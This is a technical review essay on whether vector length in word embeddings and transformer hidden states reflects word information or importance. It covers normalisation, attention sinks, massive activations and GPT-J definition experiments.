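Newer vectors show a similar pattern. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) derives one fixed vector per word from a model that represents whole sentences. Among the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of English texts, proper nouns had the longest vectors on average of any part of speech. Two further steps, meant to improve sentence representations, raised the rank correlation between vector length and word rarity from 0.39 to 0.43 and then 0.49. Shortening the vectors of frequent words reduces their influence on the average of a sentence's word vectors, which seems to make that average represent the sentence better.

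The third row of the table covers pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat. The narrower term should be more informative, so Oyama and colleagues predicted that the word with the shorter vector was the broader one. Before the correction, this prediction was correct for 94% of pairs in which the broader term was also the more frequent, but for only 25% of the others, because length mostly tracked frequency. After the correction, the figures were 76% and 62%, an improvement overall despite the drop in the first group. In the second group, accuracy was 75% on one of the four datasets and 55% to 59% on the other three.

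This test measures how specific a word is, and the more specific word in a pair is often the less important one. The theory predicts that "cat" has a shorter vector than "munchkin", even though "cat" is the more central concept by almost any standard.

Keywords come closer to what people mean by important concepts. Oyama and colleagues ranked the words in each document and checked how high human-chosen keywords ranked. They scored each word by its information gain multiplied by its number of occurrences, instead of by vector length, because a single document is too short to train vectors on. On 10 of 15 datasets, this did better than frequency alone, frequency times entropy, and a random ranking. On one set of 30 articles, it scored 36.9, against 15.9 for frequency and 4.9 for random order, on a scale where 100 means that a keyword always comes first. But frequency did better on some collections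 of short abstracts, and on one of these the method was no better than chance.

Multiplying by frequency matters because a word that appears once in a long article may have a very high information gain and still not be what the article is about. A keyword has to be both informative and frequent, and even in skip-gram, vector length at best measures only how informative a word is.

### Why the training objective matters

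The theorem depends on an unusual feature of skip-gram with negative sampling. The model's noise words follow the frequencies of the text, so it doesn't need to learn from scratch that "the" is common. Yokoi and colleagues give the share of "the" in large English corpora as about 6% and that of "isotropy" as about 3 in 100 million. The natural logarithms of these shares differ by 14.3. If noise words had exactly these frequencies, this gap would cancel out of the dot products, which would then depend only on how a word's neighbours differ from the text as a whole. Mikolov and colleagues found that raising the frequencies to the power 3/4 worked better, which leaves about a quarter of the gap for the model to learn.

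An ordinary softmax has no such correction. Without a separate bias term for each word, the vectors themselves have to make "the" likely and "isotropy" unlikely. Yokoi and colleagues argue that models trained with a softmax therefore show the opposite pattern, with frequent, uninformative words tending to have longer vectors. They cite theory and measurements for one such model of word vectors and extend the conclusion to language models. The measurements on transformers described earlier are more mixed, but the theory explains why a result about word2vec need not carry over to a transformer's vocabulary.

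Processing the vectors after training can also create the relationship. Yokoi and colleagues whitened published vectors from GloVe, another method for learning word vectors, weighting each word by its frequency. Among the 500 most frequent words, rarer ones then had longer vectors. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers weighted every word equally.

Frequency weighting also made the vectors better at estimating sentence similarity. Their estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.46 for the original GloVe vectors, 0.52 after equal weighting and 0.67 after frequency weighting. Part of this gain comes from length. Yokoi and colleagues combined the directions from equal weighting with the lengths from frequency weighting and found that the lengths had a critical effect on performance. This is about the strongest practical evidence that length can carry useful information, but it covers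 only averages of static word vectors.

### Hidden states

The theorem can extend to language models because a model's output layer has the same mathematical form as skip-gram. The final hidden state replaces the word vector, and the output embeddings replace the context vectors. Information gain then measures how far the model's prediction at one position is from its average prediction. This version of the theorem doesn't apply to the lengths of the input or output embeddings.

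A high information gain means that the model makes a confident, unusual prediction from that hidden state. It also doesn't measure the importance of the current token, which may be quite ordinary. If a model has read "in spite" and is certain that "of" comes next, the information gain is the negative logarithm of the average probability of "of". If that average is 2%, the gain is 3.9. If the model is certain of a token whose average probability is one in a million, the gain is 13.8.

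Oyama and colleagues ran 2,000 sentences through four models. They compared each final hidden state's information gain with its squared distance from the state with the lowest information gain, then repeated the comparison after applying the whitening-like transformation.

| Model | R², untransformed | R², transformed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
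| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The paper concludes that an approximate linear relationship appears to hold overall. That is generous, since only RoBERTa's untransformed states come close to skip-gram's 0.831. According to the theory, the transformation should improve the fit, but it made the fit much worse for BERT and RoBERTa. The paper also reports cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.98 between the two quantities, but these are weak evidence because both quantities are always positive, so their cosine can be high even if neither predicts the other.

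Averaging a token's hidden states over many contexts gives a clearer pattern. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, ran about 739,000 sentences from novels and other books through versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. By the identity used earlier for GPT-J's embeddings, each token's average squared length is the squared length of its mean plus the variance around the mean. In the middle layers, the average squared length was nearly the same for every token, so a token with a longer mean had a smaller variance. In BERT, for instance, the average squared length of "once" was 494.1, with 239.9 from the mean and 254.2 from the variance. For "winked" it was 485.6, with 404.5 from the mean and 81.1 from the variance.

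Individual hidden states of "once" and "winked" are thus about equally long, so the length of a single one doesn't show which word carries more meaning. Only their means differ in length. The mean for "once" is shorter because its hidden states point in more varied directions and partly cancel. Schakel and Wilson explain vector length in word2vec in much the same way.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, citing Oyama and colleagues, interpret a long mean as a sign of strong meaning. It seems safer to say that it indicates a consistent meaning. The measure also has a frequency bias. A token that occurs only once has no variance, so its mean is as long as the identity allows. With *n* occurrences, the squared length of the mean is too high by about the variance divided by *n*. For a token as variable as "once", the excess would be about 25 after ten occurrences. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira limited the effect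 by fitting their trend lines only to tokens that occurred between 10 and 100,000 times.

### Measuring information by its effect on the model

Cho, Yang and colleagues reject this way of measuring information in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (September 2026). They consider a token that never occurred in training. They argue that its vectors would still be random and would barely overlap with the directions that the model's attention heads respond to, so the token would hardly affect the output. Yet a measure based on frequency would assign it infinite information.

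The objection holds for the negative logarithm of frequency, which goes to infinity as frequency goes to zero. It is less fair to Oyama and colleagues, whom Cho and colleagues name as their example. Oyama and colleagues compare a word's neighbours with the text as a whole, so their measure is undefined for a word that never occurs. In text8, it can't exceed the logarithm of 17 million, or about 16.6, because no neighbour is rarer than one word in 17 million. Oyama and colleagues also corrected for the inflated scores of rare words.

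The assumption that an unseen token would do nothing is also doubtful. Training moves the output embeddings even of tokens that never occur, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" had a dramatic effect on ChatGPT's answers. Still, Cho and colleagues have a point, because how much a word reveals about a text is a separate question from how much it influences a model, and the information-gain theorem covers only the first.

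Their alternative is to measure a word's influence on the model's answers directly. They chose 800 words in 16 categories, including famous people, ordinary first names and common objects, and inserted each into 150 questions with fixed answer options, such as whether the word's gender is male or female. For each word and question, they compared the model's answer probabilities with the average over all 800 words, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is at most log 2, or about 0.69. A word's score is its average divergence over the 150 questions.

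In ten models, from BERT to models with about 30 billion parameters, words with more specific meanings or lower frequencies generally scored higher. The result held when Cho and colleagues compared only words made of two tokens, so the number of tokens in rare words doesn't fully explain it. The hidden states of high-scoring words also varied less across 128 sentence templates, which fits the contrast between "once" and "winked".

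The scores depend on which questions and comparison words are used. A name like "Newton" may score well partly because many of the questions have a clear answer for it. But the measure isn't circular, because it doesn't judge a vector's importance by the vector itself, and it works for any token a model can read.

Each attention head responds most strongly to certain directions in the hidden state. In Llama 3.2-1B, the hidden states of high-scoring words tended to extend farther along these directions, especially the ones that control what a head copies to other positions. This is a correlation, and a vector's overall norm may not reflect its length along these few directions, which were chosen for their role in the network. A test of the original claim using this measure would need to check whether longer embeddings have higher scores among words of equal frequency.

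## How a transformer uses and discards vector length

A transformer may be unable to use any information that a vector's length carries about a word, because each layer works from a normalised copy of the residual stream, and normalisation removes nearly all information about length. Length still affects the output through the sum in the residual stream, the output layer's scores and the attention mechanism, but a longer vector does not simply count as more important in any of them.

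### What normalisation removes

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If *m* is the mean of the squared coordinates of *x*, then

RMSNorm(*x*) = *g* ⊙ *x* / √(*m* + *ε*).

Here *g* is a list of learned scaling factors, ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, and *ε* is a small constant, typically about 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying *x* by a positive number *a* multiplies *m* by *a*². After cancelling *a* from the top and bottom,

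RMSNorm(*ax*) = *g* ⊙ *x* / √(*m* + *ε*/*a*²).

Without *ε*, the output would be exactly the same for *x* and *ax*. The same is true of LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. That mean is also multiplied by *a*, so *a* still cancels. The learned shift that LayerNorm adds at the end does not depend on *x*.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, prove this invariance and derive the effect of *ε*. Once a vector is long enough for *ε* to be negligible, the output's sensitivity to length falls as the inverse cube of that length. They also point out that the learned scaling factors cannot restore the lost lengths, because the same factors apply to every token.

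A typical GPT-J token vector has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 2. With the usual *ε*, its normalised copy is 99.5% of the size it would be without *ε*, and doubling the vector's length raises this to 99.9%. At a length of 0.2, the figure is 70%. OLMoE's unused embeddings, which are about 3 trillionths long, remain practically zero after normalisation. A layer therefore receives nearly the same input when a long vector is made longer, but a much smaller input when the vector's length is close to zero.

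Normalisation also gives the origin a special role, because the directions that the layers receive are measured from it.

### A learned vector whose length has no effect

In *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters that runs two computations at each position. The first summarises the text so far, and the second predicts the next token. The second always starts from the same learned vector, the pause embedding, and gathers information about the text through attention. Adding the second computation lowered the loss from 2.896 to 2.867 after 100 billion tokens of training.

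During training, the pause embedding grew to about 40 times its initial length. The model normalises the vector before using it, so a copy one-fortieth as long would give practically the same predictions. Updates at right angles to a vector lengthen it, so an embedding can grow this much even if it doesn't encode an important concept.

The pause embedding's direction is more informative than its length. Its nearest tokens by cosine similarity are the comma, the full stop, the line break, "the" and "and", with cosines of 0.25 to 0.46. Langford and colleagues conclude that the embedding points modestly towards the most common continuations, which is a sensible starting point for a prediction.

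### Length in the residual stream

An ordinary input embedding enters the residual stream at its original length, so later additions turn a long one less than a short one. If an embedding has length *ℓ* and the layers add a vector of length *s* at a right angle to it, the cosine between the embedding and the sum is

*ℓ* / √(*ℓ*² + *s*²).

Adding a vector of length 3 at right angles to an embedding of length 1 gives a sum whose cosine with the original embedding is 0.32. For an embedding of length 6, the cosine is 0.89. The table extends this calculation to several additions of length 3, all at right angles to one another.

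| Number of additions | Embedding of length 1 | Embedding of length 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

A long embedding therefore preserves the token's identity through more layers. That might help with a word whose meaning hardly depends on context. It could be a problem for a fragment like "ocode", which has one of the longest embeddings in gpt-oss, because the model has to replace the fragment's meaning with that of the whole word.

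The direct effect may also fade quickly. In one of the models Shin measured, the median hidden state at the 7th layer was over 36 times as long as any input embedding. If everything the layers added were at right angles to the embedding, the cosine between the embedding and a state of that length would be less than 0.03.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the effects of changing direction and length in Pythia-410M, whose middle-layer hidden states typically have lengths of 15 to 25. They moved every hidden state in eight middle layers by a fixed distance, either by rotating it or by changing its length. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368, while changing the length raised it by only 0.009. At a distance of 5, the increases were 3.76 and 0.70.

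So direction matters much more than length here, but length still matters. Rescaling a hidden state hardly changes the update that the next layer computes from it, so the damage must come mainly from adding that update to a state of the wrong length. This changes the direction of a shortened state too much and that of a lengthened state too little.

Two of their other results are harder to interpret. On subject-verb agreement, changing lengths by 5 cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%. Rotation nearly doubled the model's loss, so its small effect on grammar is odd, and the test used only 200 sentence pairs. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. Vardhan and Teja suspect the normalisation layer is the cause, but rescaling a vector doesn't change the output of either RMSNorm or LayerNorm.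 The cause may instead be the length of TinyLlama's hidden states relative to the changes.

Experiments on steering separate the two roles more clearly. Steering means pushing a model's hidden states towards a direction associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment from hidden states. Classifiers given only the directions did almost as well as those given the full vectors, while those given only the lengths did little better than chance.

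They then rotated hidden states until their cosine with the concept direction was 0.7 and multiplied their lengths by 0.9 to 1.2. Length had little effect on how strongly the concept showed in the output, but the model's general ability to predict text was best in every trial when they made the states 20% longer.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for other information, and the arithmetic supports a similar claim. If a state starts nearly at right angles to the concept, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 without changing its length shrinks the rest of it to 71% of its former length. Lengthening the whole state by 20% brings that part back up to 86%, so later additions are less likely to obscure it.

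### Output embeddings and extreme scores

Normalisation after the last layer removes the length of the hidden state but doesn't change the output embeddings. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes how normalisation places every final hidden state on a sphere, the learned scaling factors stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the output matrix maps the ellipsoid to scores. To become more confident, the model has to change the hidden state's direction, because normalisation removes any added length.

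A token's score is the length of its output embedding multiplied by how far the hidden state extends in the embedding's direction. Suppose "June" competes with nine other tokens that all score 0, and the hidden state extends 1 unit either along the "June" embedding or in the opposite direction.

| Length of the "June" embedding | Probability when aligned | Probability when opposed |
|---|---|---|
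| 1 | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 0.2% |

If the hidden state is at a right angle to the embedding, the probability is 10% whatever the embedding's length. A long output embedding therefore makes the token's probability more sensitive to context without making the token more likely overall. If the embedding points away from most hidden states, greater length makes the token less likely in nearly every context. This may be why the longest embeddings in GPT-2 tend to belong to tokens the model rarely produces.

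### Attention weights and the vectors they multiply

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the normalised hidden state at each position. The dot products of one position's query with the keys at other positions determine the attention weights, which sum to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a final matrix converts the result into an update to the residual stream.

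Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a large attention weight has little effect if it multiplies a short vector. Early studies of attention had often used the weights alone to measure which tokens mattered. The paper writes the head's output as a sum of terms *αf*(*x*), where *α* is the weight and *f*(*x*) is the value vector after the output matrix, so each position contributes a vector of length *α*‖*f*(*x*)‖.

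BERT's heads gave very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the separator's transformed vectors were short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributed little. Frequent words also had shorter transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between vector length and how far down the frequency list a word stood. Attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

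*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2, where tokens with low attention weights can have much longer value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

These results concern the length of *f*(*x*), so they don't support reading the hidden state's length as importance. The head computes *f*(*x*) from a normalised hidden state, so making the hidden state longer does not make *f*(*x*) longer. The length of *f*(*x*) depends on the hidden state's direction, because the head's matrices stretch some directions and shrink others. The same hidden state can therefore produce a long vector in one head and a short one in another.

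Researchers have since applied the idea to saving memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, and many methods shrink the cache by deleting the least useful entries. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) found that, in Mistral-7B, ranking tokens by attention weight gives a different order than ranking them by the size of their transformed value vectors. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) lists three recent methods that multiply the two. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes that, over any stretch of future text, a token's average direct contribution exactly equals its average attention weight times the length of its value vector.

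But a token's contribution is different from the effect of deleting it. When a method deletes a token, the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives a formula for the new output. If the head's output was *o* and the deleted token had weight *α* and value *v*, the output changes by

*α* / (1 − *α*) × (*o* − *v*).

If a token's value vector *v* equals the head's current output *o*, deleting the token changes nothing, however long *v* is. But suppose a separator has a value vector of length zero and receives 90% of the weight. It contributes nothing to the sum, yet deleting it makes the head's output ten times as long. The effect of deleting a token depends on how far its value vector lies from the head's current output. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* criticizes methods that use only the size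 of the contribution for the same reason.

Queries and keys have lengths too. A longer query increases the differences between the scores at that position, so the weights concentrate on fewer tokens. A longer key makes its token's scores more extreme for every query, much as a longer output embedding does. Tao and colleagues tested whether models use key lengths by shuffling them between texts without changing the keys' directions. In a standard model with 190 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.188.

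Newer models such as OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 also normalise queries and keys. In one such model, the same shuffle raised the loss by only 0.00012. Yet at 7 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.89 for the standard version and 2.90 for the normalised one. Models evidently use key lengths when these vary, but can do about as well without them.

### Asking GPT-J to define artificial vectors

The most vivid evidence that distance might encode concepts comes from experiments on GPT-J by mwatkins, who replaced a token's embedding with an artificial vector and asked the model for "a typical definition" of it. mwatkins sampled 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000, and counted themes in the answers by searching for keywords.

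GPT-J defined the centroid as "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of 1 from the centroid, where nearly all real tokens lie, its definitions of random vectors were still mostly about group members, along with positions of power and states of being. Farther out, the definitions also covered royalty, clergy, animals, holes and small round objects. They were most varied at distances of about 5 to 10, and beyond about 500 they were again mostly generic definitions about group membership.

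The vectors' directions explain part of this pattern. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and a random displacement is nearly perpendicular to the centroid vector. The next table gives the share of a vector's squared length that comes from the displacement.

| Distance from centroid | Share from random displacement | Typical definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | people in or outside groups |
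| 1 | 25% | groups, power, states of being |
| 5 | 89% | close to the greatest variety |
| 10 | 97% | close to the greatest variety |
| 100 | 99.97% | still varied |
| 500 | over 99.99% | increasingly generic |

Near the centroid, all the vectors point in almost the same direction, so the first layer receives almost the same input and the answers are similar. Farther away, the directions spread out and the answers vary more.

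Another explanation for the peak, suggested by the commenter Jan Kulveit, is that distances of 5 to 10 might be typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander". This is plausible if a vector of that length resembles a hidden state in which early layers have combined several tokens. Measuring GPT-J's early hidden states at the ends of such phrases would test this. The peak alone is weak evidence for it, because the changing directions would also make the answers more varied.

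Changes in direction can't explain why the answers become generic again. Between 10 and 500, a vector's direction changes by less than 10 degrees, so the normalised input to the first layer hardly changes, while the vector's length in the residual stream grows about fiftyfold.

jacob_drori, commenting on mwatkins (2024), in *Mapping the semantic void II*, proposed a mechanism. An early attention head might add a component that marks the position as the word to define, and a later head might look for that mark. If the mark has length 3 and is at a right angle to the embedding, it makes up 0.83 of the normalised vector's length when the embedding has length 2, but only 0.02 when the embedding has length 145. The later head then fails to find the word, and the model gives a generic definition.

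jacob_drori had not checked this, but the results for real tokens fit it well. mwatkins moved ten token embeddings along straight lines away from the centroid. GPT-J still defined " broccoli" as a vegetable or plant at a distance of 145, where the vector was about 70 times its normal length. Slightly farther out, the definition changed to a member of a group. For " transistor", " radio" and " trumpet", the switch came at about 126, 177 and 227. Making an embedding longer did not give the concept a richer definition, and eventually the model lost it.

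As the vector for " broccoli" moved towards the centroid, GPT-J classified it as a vegetable only until the distance fell to about 0.53. The vector still had a length of about 1.8 at that point, but the part that distinguished it from other tokens made up only about 9% of the vector's squared length.

When mwatkins measured distance from the origin instead of the centroid, no coherent strata appeared. The origin gave a generic definition, but vectors 0.05 away gave answers as varied as those about 1.7 from the centroid. Normalisation can explain the sudden change, because even a very short vector has a direction. It doesn't explain why those answers were less varied than those at distances of 5 to 10 from the centroid, although such short vectors add almost nothing to the residual stream and *ε* shrinks their normalised copies.

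Strata can be absent only fairly close to the origin. A random vector 500 from the origin is typically 500.003 from the centroid, so at that distance sampling around the origin is practically the same as sampling around the centroid. The generic answers should therefore reappear far from the origin too.

mwatkins came to doubt that normalisation was central because GPT-J gives similar generic answers when asked to define an empty pair of quotation marks, with no artificial vector involved. A follow-up, *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, extended the experiments to 16 models. Many gave the same strangely specific answers, such as someone outside the Mormon church, and two Pythia models gave that answer for the empty quotation marks as well. The follow-up concludes that this rules out a central role for normalisation.

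That conclusion is too strong. The empty quotation marks show what a model outputs when it has nothing to define, but not why it responds to a very long vector as if there were nothing to define. jacob_drori's mechanism predicts similar answers in the two cases. One test would be to shorten the vector in the residual stream while keeping the first layer's normalised input the same. If the mechanism is right, the specific definition should return.

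mwatkins tentatively described the strata as a primitive "ontology", or scheme of basic categories, arranged by distance from the centroid. The recurrence of the same themes across models is interesting, but it may reflect similar training text and a shared habit of guessing at definitions. The themes also depend on the question. When mwatkins asked what the word meant "according to the dictionary", about 90% of the answers at a distance of 0.1 were "to be" or "to become", with no people or groups. In five of the 16 models, including both versions of GPT-2, the definitions at very large distances broke down into nonsense instead of becoming generic.

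Real tokens are an even bigger problem for the ontology. " broccoli", " London" and " thief" all lie at a distance of about 1 from the centroid, as do random vectors that GPT-J defines as members of groups, so the model must be using their directions to tell them apart.

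## Very long hidden states inside the network

The longest hidden states in a large language model mostly belong to the first token of the text and to some full stops and line breaks. In some models, setting a few coordinates of these states to zero leaves the model unable to predict text. But the states are nearly identical from one text to the next, so their length can't encode what a particular text is about.

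### Which positions, and how long

Sun, Chen and colleagues made the pattern widely known in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call a coordinate of a hidden state a *massive activation* if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. A middle layer typically has only a few.

| Model | Two largest coordinates | Median | Largest relative to median |
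|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | about 13,000 times |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | about 3,200 times |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | about 24,000 times |

Within a model, the massive activations always occupy the same few coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533 of the 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. The tokens that have them differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has them, while in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break does too. In Mixtral and LLaMA2-70B, they also occur at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

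The ratios are less extreme for whole vectors, because thousands of small coordinates add up. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports that after the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of first tokens have an average length of 932, compared with 47 for those of ordinary later tokens, a ratio of about 20.

The longest hidden state in LLaMA2-7B probably belongs to the full stop or line break. The model has four massive activations, two at each of two positions. The smaller two are 802 and 477, and a vector with those two coordinates has a length of 933. That is almost exactly the average for first tokens, which suggests that the smaller pair belongs to the first token and the larger pair to the full stop or line break. The larger pair gives a length of about 3,040, 65 times that of an ordinary token.

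These positions usually carry little meaning, but there are exceptions. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found massive activations at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models. They found none in one version of OLMo 2.

### One direction for every text

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 passages from Wikipedia through LLaMA2-7B and collected every hidden state longer than 500, from all layers and positions. The average angle between two of these states was 3.1 degrees, whereas two random directions in that space would be about 90 degrees apart. In seven other models, the average ranged from 1 to 8 degrees.

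The shared direction comes from the model's weights. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others. The direction it stretches most is its leading right singular vector, and the output then points along its leading left singular vector. A transformer layer isn't a matrix, but Wang and colleagues approximate it by one. They assume that the layer receives a single token, so attention reduces to a fixed matrix *A*. They then fit a matrix *F* to the feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. With the residual connections, the whole layer becomes

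*x* → *x* + (*A* + *F* + *FA*) *x*.

The leading left singular vector of this combined matrix predicts the direction of very long states from the weights alone. In LLaMA2-7B, the predictions from layers 2 and 31 were 6 and 3 degrees from the measured direction, respectively. The feed-forward block of layer 2 raises the average length of first tokens from 3.49 to 932. Layers 3 to 30 add comparatively little, so the long vector stays almost unchanged in the residual stream. Layer 31 then cancels it by adding a vector of similar length in the opposite direction.

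The direction of these hidden states hardly changes when developers train a finished model further. LLaMA2-7B's direction is close to those of its chat and programming versions but nearly perpendicular to LLaMA3-8B's. Wang and colleagues therefore propose using the direction, which carries no information about the text, as a signature that shows which model another was derived from.

### What makes a token's state explode

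The feed-forward block in layer 2 greatly lengthens a vector only if the vector has a large enough component along one particular input direction. Wang and colleagues measured a component of about 1.5 for any token in first position. When they moved the same token to second position, the component was usually much smaller.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference matters so much. Feed-forward blocks in Llama models multiply pairs of linear functions of their input. In the block that creates the long states, both functions in some pairs respond to nearly the same direction, so the output grows roughly with the square of the input's component along that direction. Under this rule, if a component of 1.5 produces a length of 930, a component of 0.15 produces only about 9.

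Almost any token develops a very long hidden state when it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary token of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. The same tokens rarely developed massive activations later in the text. "June" and "the" would both have very long states at the start of a text and ordinary ones in the middle, although their meanings are the same in both places.

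In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token is special because it can attend only to itself, so attention always applies the same fixed matrix to it. The resulting vector has a large component along the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. In LLaMA2-7B, even random vectors that correspond to no token became longer than ordinary states when Wang and colleagues put them in the first position.

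The hidden states of full stops and line breaks come to point in the same direction, but through a different process. When Wang and colleagues removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B and fed in each vocabulary token alone, the full stop, its Chinese equivalent, the line break and the marker that begins a text were among the five longest after layer 2. They conclude that attention plays an insignificant part for these tokens. But it must play some part, because only the first full stop in a text becomes very long, and an earlier full stop can affect a later one only through attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues offer an explanation consistent with this, in which many early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, putting them in much the same situation as a first token.

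*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the long hidden states of Qwen3-4B to layer 7. There, the normalisation layer's learned scaling factors favour the first token, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls whether the output becomes massive. This coordinate varies by model but not by text.

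It is less clear why training produces such weights. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is attention that only looks backward, partly because BERT and its relatives, whose attention looks in both directions, have no such states. They also cite Mistral, which limits how far back attention can look, because they saw no very long hidden states at the first token there. But Sun, Chen and colleagues report massive activations at the first token in Mistral-7B, and Owen and colleagues found them in a later version, so Mistral is poor evidence for this explanation.

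### Attention sinks

The positions with very long states usually also receive a large share of the model's attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the marker that begins the text. A position that receives such a large share of attention is called an *attention sink*, though the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) stresses that the token must also contribute little meaning.

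Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights have to add up to 1. When the specific thing a head attends to is absent, the head can't set all its weights to zero, but it can keep its output small by putting nearly all its weight on a position with a short value vector. In the earlier example, a separator with a zero value vector took 90% of the weight, which cut the head's output to a tenth of what it would otherwise have been.

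Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker that begins the text. Of the tokens they plotted, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Like the marker, the separator tokens that Kobayashi and colleagues studied in BERT receive high attention and have short value vectors.

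A very long hidden state can produce a very short value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys are unusually short as well. The token still attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which makes up for the keys' short length.

A hidden state's extreme length hides information about its token, because normalisation scales every coordinate down in proportion to that length. For LLaMA2-7B's longest state, dividing by the root mean square turns coordinates of 2,622 and 1,547 into about 55 and 33, while a coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Whatever the state still holds about its own token almost disappears, so the next layer receives nearly the same vector every time, and attention heads can use that vector as a fixed target.

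Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also stop information from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. They changed one word of a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the hidden states of Gemma 7B. The change spread much more when they left out the marker that begins the text. The experiment shows that the sink affects how the model processes every other token, though it doesn't show that sinks develop because they limit mixing.

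### Vital to the model but constant across texts

The strongest evidence about what the long states contain comes from changing them. Sun, Chen and colleagues altered the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the network run as usual. In one version of the experiment they set the values to zero, and in the other they replaced them with their averages over 100 other texts.

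*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 71.9% to 37.5%. Setting the same number of ordinary coordinates to zero had no harmful effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.9%.

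Setting the massive activations to zero removes them altogether, while replacing them with their average keeps their usual size and removes only the variation between texts. LLaMA2-13B works just as well with the average, so the massive activations act like a constant built into the network. The model depends on this constant, but a value that is the same for every text carries no information about the text being read, so it doesn't represent "June", "conference" or any other concept in the input.

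Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models. Replacing the values with their average was harmless in nearly every case, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely.

| Model | Perplexity, unaltered | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
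| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. Some did not break, so massive activations are not always causally important. Some of Falcon-7B's massive activations are exceptions in that they occur at words with a clear meaning. Owen and colleagues used one set of averages for the first position and another for all later positions, so those words received values averaged over many different tokens. The model predicted text equally well with these values.

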